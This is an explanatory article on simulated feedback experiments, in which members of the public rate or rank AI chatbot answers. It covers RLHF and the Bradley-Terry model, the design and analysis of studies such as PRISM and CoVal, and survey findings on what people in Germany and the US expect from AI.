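# Simulated feedback experiments: measuring what the public wants from AI outputs

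## What is a simulated feedback experiment?

A simulated feedback experiment is a study in which members of the public reward, penalise, rate or choose between answers from an AI system as if their feedback would train it. No deployed model learns from this feedback. Researchers run these studies to find out how people want AI systems to behave. The researchers work in several fields (machine learning, survey research, psychology) that have no common name for the method, so two studies can differ a lot in what participants did and what they believed they were doing.

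In a simple trial, a participant reads a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and one answer to it. The researchers have told her that a reward will make answers like this one more likely and a penalty will make them less likely. She thinks the answer dodges the question, so she gives it a mild penalty.

The researcher can learn little from that penalty alone, because the participant might equally have disliked the answer's length or tone. By varying the answers and collecting many responses, the researcher can learn which features people reward, how strongly, and whether older and younger people, for example, reward different ones. The instruction about future answers is meant to make each response less a report of taste and more like a vote on how the system should treat everyone who asks.

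Real studies depart from this scheme. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts (the text a user sends to the model), ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants then rated six criteria that an answer might meet on a scale from −10 to 10, as Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues describe in *CoVal* (2026). Negative numbers meant "avoid this", positive numbers meant "do this", and the size of the number showed how much they cared. This comes close to reward and penalty, except that participants applied the scale to descriptions of an answer rather than to the answer itself. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants scored AI answers on political topics using seven graded questions and left written comments. The idea that feedback changes the AI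 is most explicit in QUT GenAI Lab's *The Alignment Game*, an online demonstration rather than a study, in which visitors reward or correct an AI's answers to ethical scenarios and watch its behaviour shift.

### How feedback trains a model

The method follows the structure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. They usually train the model to imitate example answers first. RLHF itself then takes three steps.

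First, people judge outputs, typically by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise comparison). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this design is used because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some early projects let raters use an eight-point scale to rate how strongly they preferred an answer, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

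Second, a reward model learns to predict the judgments. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Developers commonly tie these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices that raters made. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

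Third, developers train the language model towards high predicted reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well. No person needs to read these answers. The instruction in the bare-bones trial is therefore roughly true of RLHF, but a rater's reward affects the language model only after the reward model has combined it with many other judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the standard procedure treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference.

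Whoever supplies the judgments in the first step shapes the final model, so a developer could in principle bring in public opinion by replacing its paid raters with a cross-section of the public. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, quote a 2018 claim by Jan Leike and colleagues that the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback. Kreuter, in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treats RLHF as a form of survey design, but objects that the preferences it yields in practice are "neither free-form nor pluralistic". Lambert and colleagues use the name "reward model" because the model serves as a target for optimisation and may poorly represent what people value.

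A simulated feedback experiment avoids part of this problem. Researchers can keep every individual judgment and see who gave it, and they don't have to combine the judgments into one score.

### Stated and contextual preferences

Pollsters have an older method, which is to ask people in general terms what they want from AI. The answers are called stated preferences. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. Respondents strongly supported features aimed at accuracy, reliability and safety, but were less enthusiastic about measures to reduce bias.

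Simulated feedback experiments measure contextual preferences, which researchers infer from how people rate or choose between particular answers. Economists have a similar term, "revealed preference", but it carries assumptions about how choices relate to preferences that ratings of chatbot answers may not meet.

One advantage of a simulated feedback experiment over a poll is that participants react to a specific output. A person who tells a pollster that AI should be accurate has not had to decide how much detail is too much, or what the system should do when an accurate answer offends someone. For a similar, practical reason, when OpenAI wanted views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it showed people relevant prompts and answers instead of asking them to read and comment on the whole text.

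Choosing between answers also forces people to make trade-offs, which rating criteria does not. For a prompt in the CoVal data about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to the criterion that the answer should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to the criterion that it should include relevant Islamic context. (The two averages may come from different people, since participants wrote in some of the criteria and only the writer rated those.) For the universal basic income question, also from CoVal, participants gave positive ratings to criteria for including arguments on both sides, statistics, historical examples and a short history of the idea. Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer with a full score would have to be overly long. People can endorse all of these things in the abstract,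 but they have to give some of them up when they rank four actual answers.

However, participants can weigh only the trade-offs in the answers they see. As Lambert points out, the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. The researchers also choose the prompts. One limitation OpenAI lists for its own study is that participants judged answers in isolation. For example, they could approve of an erotic story without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users come to rely on the system emotionally. A poll about policy may do better there because pollsters can include the wider consequences in the question.

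### Simulated, training and live feedback

The same act, such as picking the better of two answers, can have quite different meanings depending on who does it and what follows.

| Kind of feedback | Who gives it | What they know about its use | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training feedback | Paid raters | They judge answers for a developer, under its instructions | The reward model, and through it the language model |
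| Live feedback | People using a deployed system | Often little | Future models, or only the developer's evaluations |
| Simulated feedback | Lay participants in a study | Whatever the researchers tell them | No deployed model |

Developers buy training feedback from suppliers under contract. Lambert describes contracts that run for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries of data, and says a smaller one costs around $500,000. The buyer and supplier agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. A paid rater who marks an answer down may therefore be applying the developer's rule rather than her own view. This makes training feedback a doubtful guide to what the public wants, even if it is useful for building a product.

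Live feedback comes from people with a real question and a stake in the answer. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two answers that the system offers side by side. How their feedback is then used is often unclear. According to Lambert, such choices may train later models or only compare existing ones, depending on the application. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offers a user two responses, and can only "presume" that the choice will train a future reward model. If researchers who study RLHF don't know, ordinary users probably don't either. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) says a feedback form should make clear, among other things, who will see the feedback and whether it will be used for retraining. It warns that people who cannot tell may stay silent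 or give meaningless responses.

In a simulated feedback experiment, researchers choose whether to ask participants simply for their own preferences or have them act as trainers of an AI. This choice can affect how participants behave. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who believed their decisions were training an AI behaved differently, and continued to do so after learning that the training had stopped.

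These experiments are "simulated" in that the feedback isn't used to train a deployed model, but it may well have other effects. OpenAI compared its participants' rankings with its Model Spec and adopted some changes to the document as a result, so the participants did influence the company's models, but through a written policy and an internal review.

Some authors use "simulated feedback" in a different sense, for feedback that a language model produces in place of a human respondent. In *RLHS* (2025), participants dealt with two shops' chatbots and said which shop they preferred. A language model standing in for customers matched the majority's preference in all ten scenarios that the researchers checked. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model had to reproduce the individual responses of people who had played buyers in an experiment. It was right 61.6% of the time, which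 the researchers consider too low to replace human evaluation. The results need not conflict, since the majority view of 30 people per scenario is easier to match than one person's choice. In both cases, the researchers judged the model's answers against human ones, and the experiments on what the public wants are those that collect the human answers.

### What has to hold for the method to work

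Feedback can show what the public wants only if participants have a preference about the answer in front of them, the task captures that preference, and the preference carries over to real use. None of these conditions can be taken for granted. According to Lambert and colleagues, the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older theories of decision and utility include that human preferences exist and that they can be measured. They note that a minority of economists think measuring preferences is prohibitively difficult because people have preferences about their own preferences and about those of others.

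Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat how well ratings capture real preferences as a matter of degree. When one answer is plainly better than the other, most raters probably have a stable preference and the task probably captures it. Raters have no real preference about a routine greeting, but they must still rate it. Preferences on contested questions of value are harder to measure, because some people will form a view on the spot and others will respond without holding any opinion (a non-attitude). Those are also the questions on which a developer has most reason to consult the public.

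In survey research and psychology, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A common check is test-retest reliability, in which the researcher gives the same person the same item again and compares the responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives an example of weak reliability from PRISM, a dataset that includes people's ratings of chatbot answers. People differed stably in what they rewarded, but estimates for individuals, which rested on short histories of ratings, reproduced poorly. A researcher could therefore trust such data to show whether people differ, but not to show what a particular participant wants.

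*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers found an agreement rate of 63% among their annotators. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the annotators disagreed because they were careless or because they wanted different things.

Construct validity is the degree to which a task measures what the researcher means it to measure. Suppose a study asks which answer is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could give the same responses again a month later, so a reliability test would not detect the problem, but the average of their ratings would still mix three different qualities. This can happen even with a word that seems less ambiguous, such as "truthfulness". In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*,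 Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found an apparent consensus in favour of truthfulness among people who defined it in varying and even conflicting ways.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the study that produced it, for other people, other answers and other settings. Hitzig and colleagues tested part of this by using the criteria from their first study to score new answers to 140 of the prompts, then having 982 people, 297 of whom were new, rank those answers. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. So the criteria carried over modestly to new people and new answers. It is still unclear whether they carry over to real use, because participants were again ranking answers to questions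 they had not asked themselves.

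## How is such an experiment built and analysed?

The PRISM dataset illustrates most of the decisions involved in such a study, including a few that its designers came to doubt. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants.

Each participant first filled in a survey. It asked about their background and their use of AI, and listed qualities that an AI system might have, in statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed. The software stored its position as a number from 0 to 100 but did not display the number. (Most people rated factuality and helpfulness as very important, and they disagreed widely about whether an AI should reflect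 their values.)

Participants then held conversations with language models, ideally six each. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something that mattered to the participant or reflected her values, and two had to be about something controversial in her community or country. Each participant typed an opening message, and up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, answered it side by side with their names hidden. She scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers at each turn for her to score.

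Afterwards, the participant rated the winning answer to her opening message on seven of the qualities from the survey. She also rated how much each quality had mattered to her choice and commented on the conversation in her own words. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Because the same people completed the survey and scored the answers, researchers can compare each person's stated and contextual preferences. None of the 21 models learned from the sessions, but Kirk and colleagues published the data and allow others to use it to develop AI systems.

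### Choosing the participants

Kirk and colleagues wanted depth within countries and breadth across the world. For the UK and the US, they bought samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific offered such samples only for these two countries and required at least 300 people per sample. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each world region similar weight. As a result, two Western countries make up a large part of the dataset, the participants are disproportionately white and educated, and all of them read English and do paid tasks online.

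For the study in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Professional translators put the materials into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. OpenAI required participants in its own study to read English, and lists that requirement as one source of bias. The YouGov samples support much firmer claims about each country than PRISM's do, but they cover far fewer countries.

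Kirk and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the choice of participants changes the conclusions. They drew groups of PRISM participants at random, used each group's ratings to pick one model for everybody, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Small groups more often picked a model that the population rated poorly. Groups of only men, or only people aged 45 and over, tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well than a mixed group's choice.

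The number of people also limits what researchers can say about subgroups, even when each person gives many judgments. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) collected 684 judgments from 57 people and reports that preferences differed by first language and by experience with AI. That may be enough judgments for an overall average, but a comparison of language groups depends mainly on how many people are in each group. Splitting 57 people into four groups leaves few in some of them, so one unusual participant with 12 judgments can make a group look culturally different.

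### Setting the role and the instructions

Researchers next decide whose interests participants should have in mind and what standard they should apply. Kirk and colleagues told participants that their input would help researchers understand their preferences and opinions, but gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. That suits a study of disagreement, because guidance would have replaced some of the participants' standards with the researchers' own. It also means that two people who both give an answer 80 points may have done so for different reasons.

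A narrower question makes responses easier to compare. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), raters saw two conversations side by side and chose the one that would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. The raters were all judging roughly the same quality, but the researchers had decided which quality counts, and the raters had to guess how an imagined person would feel. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed a situation of their own with three versions of a chatbot (flattering, neutral and challenging), then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. Someone could sensibly pick the flattering version and still think the challenging one gave better advice.

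Participants who are told that they are training an AI for everyone have to make yet another kind of judgment. Two studies can therefore use identical answers and reach different results without either being wrong, which is a reason to publish the exact wording of the question. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people compared human and AI replies to requests for advice, and their preferences seemed to shift when the ranking question changed.

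### Supplying the prompts or letting participants write them

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, typically a single sentence of about 13 words. They judged answers to questions they had chosen, and the researchers learned what people ask about when they pick the topic. But hardly any two participants judged the same thing. As Kirk and colleagues point out, if men asked more about aliens and GPT-4 answered those questions badly, men would seem to dislike GPT-4. Even when participants asked the same question, such as whether God exists, the models selected and their exact answers could differ.

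When researchers supply the prompts, everyone judges the same material. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts on everyday uses such as travel recommendations and writing help, and showed each participant 20 of them at random. If Brazilian and French participants choose differently, the difference can't come from what they asked. But participants may have no interest in the questions, and the researchers' choice of prompts affects the findings. OpenAI selected prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer, and acknowledges that these prompts shaped the feedback it got.

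The PRISM data show that the choice of prompts can strongly affect how models rank. One small open model, Zephyr-7B, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in those with no set topic, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A study that used only one kind of prompt could have found either model to be better, depending on the kind. PRISM's guided conversation types partly address this by steering participants towards topics where people disagree, such as abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict, while letting them choose the wording.

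### Sampling answers from real models

The simplest way to get answers is to take whatever a model produces. Participants then react to the sort of text that users see, including its quirks. PRISM used 21 models from several developers for variety. The researchers asked every model to keep to about 50 words, partly so that length would not distort preferences, but most models wrote more, and the average answer had 89 words.

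Models' answers can also be too similar for a user's choice between them to show much about what she wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One person may want an answer that draws on her faith, and another may want a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the religious person still picks one, but her choice doesn't show that she wanted a religious answer. The researchers tested 21 models using two scales from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security ("survival" values) with self-expression. When they sampled four answers from the same model, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no answer on the traditional side, or none on the survival side.

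There are two ways around this. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues curated three answers to each prompt by hand, one at each end of a value scale and one balanced, and added an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. For larger datasets, they asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values from 30% to 53%. OpenAI also combined three answers written to reflect different opinions with one from GPT-4o.

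Designed answers let participants express preferences that they could not express by choosing among sampled answers. However, participants may be choosing among answers that no deployed model would give, and the researchers decide in advance which differences to offer. If a participant cares mostly about humour but the two answers differ only in religiosity, the researchers learn nothing about her taste for humour.

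### Editing a single feature

Participants in the PRISM study gave longer answers higher scores. They may have preferred the length itself, but longer answers may also contain more facts, come from more capable models, or be less likely to refuse the request. Recruiting more participants would not show which of these features raised the scores, because the new participants would still see answers in which the features occur together.

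To find out what one feature does, a researcher can take an answer and make a second version that differs only in that feature. For example, one version might end with the disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and the other might omit it. A computer picks at random which version each participant scores. Nobody can observe how a given participant would have scored the version she did not see, but random assignment lets the researcher estimate the average effect of the disclaimer. Because the two groups differ only by chance and the two texts only in the disclaimer, a difference in average scores larger than chance would produce must come from the disclaimer.

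PRISM also used random assignment, but its software drew whole models at random. The difference between two models' average scores is therefore close to the causal effect of getting one instead of the other, for the prompts these participants wrote. It isn't exact because the software dropped models that took more than 30 seconds to reply. The models also differed in answer length, tone, knowledge and tendency to refuse all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these people liked. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Participants preferred answers processed to reduce harmful content over the originals 66.8% of the time, which measures the effect of everything the process changed.

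It is hard to change only one thing about an answer. Deleting a disclaimer is simple, but making an answer warmer without also making it longer takes skill, and researchers increasingly use a language model to make such edits. One part of *When AI Gives Advice* used a language model to improve people's Reddit replies, with instructions to make minimal local edits and preserve the original voice. The edited replies still tended to be longer. If raters prefer them, the extra length may be part of the reason.

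*RATE* (2024) describes a way to check whether rewriting a text changes only the intended attribute, developed for reward models. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, for instance from negative to positive sentiment, and then rewrites the result to change it back. If only the sentiment changed, the final text should score the same as the original. If the scores differ, the rewriting has also changed something else, such as by fixing typos or smoothing the style. Researchers could use the same check with human raters, but they would need people to score a third version of every text.

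To make the new answers for their second study, Hitzig and colleagues had a language model revise the top-ranked answer to each prompt in up to three steps, each adding one of the participants' criteria. As a control, they had the model revise the same answer in the same number of steps with only general helpfulness and clarity as the goal. Participants ranked both revisions and the original. If the researchers had compared only the first revision with the original, they could not have told whether people liked the criteria or just liked text that a language model had polished.

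Even with a perfect edit, the experiment measures one feature's effect only on the answers that the researcher edited, and a disclaimer that annoys people in a recipe may reassure them in medical advice. The number of versions also grows fast as features are added. Covering every combination of two features, each present or absent, takes four versions, and five features take 32. PRISM can't isolate any of these effects, but its variety makes it useful for finding features worth testing.

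### Choosing a response format

Most studies use one of five formats. The table shows what a researcher learns from each format when four answers, which form six possible pairs, are on the screen.

| Format | What the participant does | What the researcher learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or penalty | Gives each answer a positive or negative score | Direction and strength for each answer | The zero point may differ between people |
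| Numerical rating | Scores each answer on one scale | The order, except for ties, and the size of the gaps | People use the scale differently |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two answers | One pair per task | Many tasks to cover all pairs, and no strength |
| Best only | Picks one of the four | Three of the six pairs | Nothing about the order of the losers |
| Best and worst | Picks one of each | Five of the six pairs | The middle two stay unordered |

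Unlike comparisons, rewards and penalties let a participant reject everything on offer. However, this method depends on participants agreeing on what zero means. A participant who takes zero to mean "acceptable" will penalise outputs that another would not.

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because they record how strongly people feel and can be turned into rankings, while rankings can't be turned into ratings. They later doubted this choice because scores piled up at 1, 50 and 100 (the two ends of the slider and its starting point), and they worried that scores could not safely be compared across people. They write that it might have been better to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both ratings and rankings and accept the extra fatigue.

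Comparisons and choices avoid the problem of scale, but analysts can overcount the data they produce. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expanded 3,144 choices of one answer out of four into 9,432 pairs by matching each chosen answer with the three rejected ones. The pairs are convenient for analysis, but they do not contain three times as much information, because each set of three comes from one decision by one person. An analysis that treated them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

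### Order and repeated items

People may favour whichever answer they read first, so researchers shuffle the order. The raters in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* saw the two conversations in random left-right order. In the comparison of flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, the versions were labelled Models A, B and C, and the software shuffled the labels for each participant. Otherwise, a preference for the label "A" could have been mistaken for a preference for flattery.

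Shuffling takes almost no effort and spreads the effect of order evenly over the answers, so the effect no longer favours any of them but still adds noise. Earlier tasks can also change how people respond to later ones. *Newsalyze* (2021), an experiment on how to make readers notice slanted news coverage, found that people were about 3% more alert to bias in the second set of tasks than in the first. If every participant had seen the same version first, the researchers could have mistaken some of this learning for a difference between versions.

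PRISM's design creates a stronger dependence of this kind. A participant's first scores decided which model stayed in the conversation, so she scored only her favourite after that. These later scores are higher and closer together than first-turn scores. Averaging all the scores a model received would overrate a model that a few participants liked very much and kept talking to. Analysts therefore usually compare models on the first turn only.

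To measure test-retest reliability, researchers repeat some items. If a study has room for 20 comparisons and uses three of them for repeats, it collects 15% fewer new comparisons. If the repeat comes soon, participants may remember their choice and repeat it to be consistent. If it comes weeks later, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, and some will not return. PRISM has no scheduled repeats, and its participants wrote new prompts and received new answers each time, so the dataset contains little direct evidence of whether someone would give the same answer the same score again.

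### Incentives and preregistration

PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The raters who compared conversations for empathy got about $3 for 15 minutes. Such payments bring in people who would never volunteer for a study of AI, but a participant earns the same for moving a slider at random as for answering carefully. Researchers therefore exclude people who fail an attention check or finish impossibly fast, which catches the worst cases.

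Economists prefer to pay people according to their answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) ran an incentivised laboratory experiment in which participants made economic choices for themselves and predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf. The participants' predictions were too close to their own choices. Such tasks suit this kind of payment because a researcher can pay out whichever of two gambles a participant chooses and can check a prediction against what the AI did. But no one can check whether participants truly prefer one answer about abortion to another, and paying them for agreeing with the majority would only teach them to guess what others think.

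Participants may also have reasons to misreport their preferences. Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some gave an offensive model a high score because it would be more entertaining to talk to for the rest of the session. They suggest asking how much people would pay for an answer, which would put preferences into a common unit. But willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has, so using it in a survey of the public would give wealthier people more weight.

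Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. For the study of flattering chatbots, the researchers registered one main prediction, that participants would choose the flattering version more often than chance. They listed further analyses, such as the effect of the order in which people tried the versions, as exploratory. Readers can then give the main test more weight than the exploratory results.

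This matters most for large datasets, because they offer so many patterns to find. When Kirk and colleagues examined how topics varied with participants' backgrounds and the type of conversation, they tested 682 coefficients at the 99% confidence level. If no real relationships had existed, about seven would have met that threshold by chance. Since 110 did, many of the relationships must be real, but a researcher who picked out one striking result could still have picked a fluke. Chen, Zheng and Zhu later analysed the PRISM data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They wrote a time-stamped plan before estimating any outcome model but did not register it publicly, and they label the analyses they added afterwards as exploratory. This is weaker than full preregistration, but it is about as much as one can ask for when the data are already public, because nobody can prove that they haven't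 looked at them.

### Estimating the effect of a randomised feature

With a single edited feature, the analysis is a subtraction:

effect = average score with the feature − average score without it

If answers with a disclaimer average 58 points and the same answers without it average 63, the estimated effect is −5 points. The researcher works out how large a difference chance alone could produce, which depends on both the number of people and the number of judgments. In the empathy study, 150 people were to make ten choices each. If all 1,500 choices were independent, an observed share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the true margin is probably wider. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each person's responses as a group.

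A conjoint experiment randomises several features at once, such as length, tone and whether the answer cites sources. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines as the average effect of one value of a feature compared with another, with the mix of the other features held the same. Suppose citing sources adds 8 points to a long answer and 2 points to a short one. If half the answers in the study are long, the average effect is 5 points. If 90% are long, it is 7.4, although no one's preferences have changed. A researcher who wants the average to apply to real use should therefore mix the features in roughly the proportions that users meet, or report the two effects separately. The effect among long answers alone, here 8 points, is called a conditional average marginal component effect.

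Researchers can also report marginal means. The marginal mean for answers with sources is their average score, whatever their other features. It shows whether people like such answers at all, which the difference between two averages can't show. An 8-point difference, for example, could mean that citing sources raised the average score from 30 to 38 or from 80 to 88.

### Regression within prompt and participant

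When nobody randomised the feature of interest, researchers try to compare answers that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, one PRISM participant might score two answers to her question 90 and 70, while another scores two answers to his question 50 and 30. She may be more generous, or his question may have been harder, but the gap is 20 points in both cases, and researchers analyse that gap.

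*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* does this with a regression (a method that estimates how several factors jointly relate to an outcome) on 29,347 first-turn answers from 1,396 of the 1,500 recruits. In simplified form:

score = conversation level + β₁ × length + β₂ × formatting + … + model + position + error

Each conversation has its own level, which accounts for everything its answers have in common, including the prompt, the person and her mood that day. In PRISM a conversation involves one person and one opening prompt, so a single term covers both. A study with supplied prompts would use one set of terms for participants and another for prompts. The "model" term accounts for the general appeal of each language model, and the "position" term for any advantage of an answer's place on the screen. The coefficient β₁ then shows how many more points longer answers received than other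 answers to the same prompt, after allowing for the other features in the equation.

This removes many rival explanations but not all of them. Two answers to the same prompt may differ in accuracy, and if the longer one is usually more accurate, β₁ will include some of the reward for accuracy. The researchers can add a measure of accuracy to the equation if they have one, but a crude measure will remove only part of the problem. The coefficients are therefore associations, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* calls them. Subtracting each conversation's level also doesn't correct for differences in how widely people spread their scores, so someone who uses the whole slider has more influence on the coefficient than someone who stays between 40 and 60.

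### The Bradley-Terry model

For comparisons, where there are no scores to average, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, here with a and b as the strengths of two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose that A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100, but nobody has compared A with C. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in strength as the logarithm of the odds. The odds that A beats B are 70 to 30, so a − b = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. Likewise, b − c = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. Adding the two gives a − c ≈ 1.25, which the formula converts to a probability of about 78% that A beats C. Multiplying the odds directly gives the same result, since 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of 3.5/4.5 ≈ 78%.

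The model lets researchers rank many answers from a fraction of the possible comparisons. For example, 21 language models form 210 pairs, but a study can collect few or no comparisons for some pairs as long as chains of comparisons connect all 21 language models. The 78% prediction is less exact than it looks, however. With only 100 comparisons behind each link, and assuming they are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 86%.

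It also depends on the assumption that A, B and C lie on a single line from worse to better. If A beats B because it is clearer, and B beats C because it is kinder, we learn little about how people would weigh clarity against whatever C offers. The model fits these two sets of comparisons perfectly whether or not the assumption holds, so the fit is no evidence for it. To test the assumption, researchers have to compare A with C directly. If A won only 45 of 100 such comparisons, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results, and a single ranking would misrepresent what people want.

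Kirk and colleagues ranked the PRISM models with a related method. They turned scores into wins and losses, treating scores within five points of each other as a tie. They then imagined a person who moves from model to model and is more likely to move to a model the more often it wins. A model's final score is the share of time this person spends on it in the long run. Wins against strong models count for more than wins against weak ones, much as in Google's original method for ranking web pages. But rankings from samples of 100 people were so noisy that the top ten models came out almost level.

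### What an average hides

All of these methods can produce one number for a whole population, but very different populations can produce the same number. Suppose that 60% of people choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons together shows a mild preference for A, which nobody in this population has. Most people strongly prefer A, and a large minority rejects it four times out of five.

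A 62% preference for A could come from a uniform population, where everyone leans slightly towards A, or from a divided one, where most people have a definite view but disagree with each other. A developer could give everyone A in the uniform population with little dissatisfaction, but in the divided one it might do better to let people choose. Researchers can't distinguish the two from one judgment per person, so they need to repeat items. If everyone independently chooses A with probability 0.62 each time, a person's two choices will agree in about 53% of cases. In the divided population they will agree in about 76%, because most people mostly stick to their view.

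Researchers can also look for the minority by estimating effects separately for different groups, such as older and younger people. This works only if people divide along a characteristic the researchers measured, and in PRISM people's backgrounds explained only part of the differences between them. The simulation in which groups picked a model for everyone shows that an average can hide a loss. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole appeared to do better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who were not white did worse. No model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others drawn at random.

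## What do people say they expect from AI outputs?

In surveys, most people say they want AI systems to be accurate and safe. They agree less about whether a system should promote particular values or behave like a person, and their answers on those points depend heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers need these stated preferences as a baseline to tell whether feedback on specific AI outputs adds anything to what an ordinary poll would find.

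### Accuracy, safety and social values

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* surveyed people in Germany and the United States in March 2024. Respondents rated "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services" from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The criteria described four aims a developer might pursue when adjusting a system's outputs.

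| Aim | What the statement described | Germany (average) | US (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Consistently accurate and reliable information | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Safety | Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Reducing bias | Efforts to find and reduce bias, for fairness between groups | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Aspirational picture of society | Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.43 | 4.55 |

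Germans put safety slightly ahead of accuracy, and Americans put accuracy first. The aspirational aim, that AI could show society as it ought to be even where that departs from the facts in the data, came last in both countries, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. Respondents may have understood this aim differently, since the statement mentioned "positive societal values" without saying whose.

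The American averages are higher than the German ones for all four aims, but the gap ranges from 0.88 points for accuracy to 0.12 for the aspirational aim, and the 0.12 gap disappears once the researchers adjust for age, politics and other characteristics. Because the gap varies this much between aims, part of it probably reflects different priorities rather than a general American tendency to give higher ratings. However, the US respondents came from Prolific and the German ones from another company's panel, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to nationality.

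Germans who used AI more rated all four aims as more important. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI use was associated with ratings 0.18 points higher for accuracy and 0.29 points higher for the aspirational aim. In the US, use had no detectable association with ratings of accuracy, safety or bias reduction. *Public Opinion on the Politics of AI Alignment* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that exposure to AI makes a population's expectations more uniform. Americans did report more exposure (10.8% had never used AI, against 26.8% of Germans). But people who expect more from AI may also use it more, and Americans' average rating for accuracy was 6.02 out of 7, which left heavy users little room to rate it higher.

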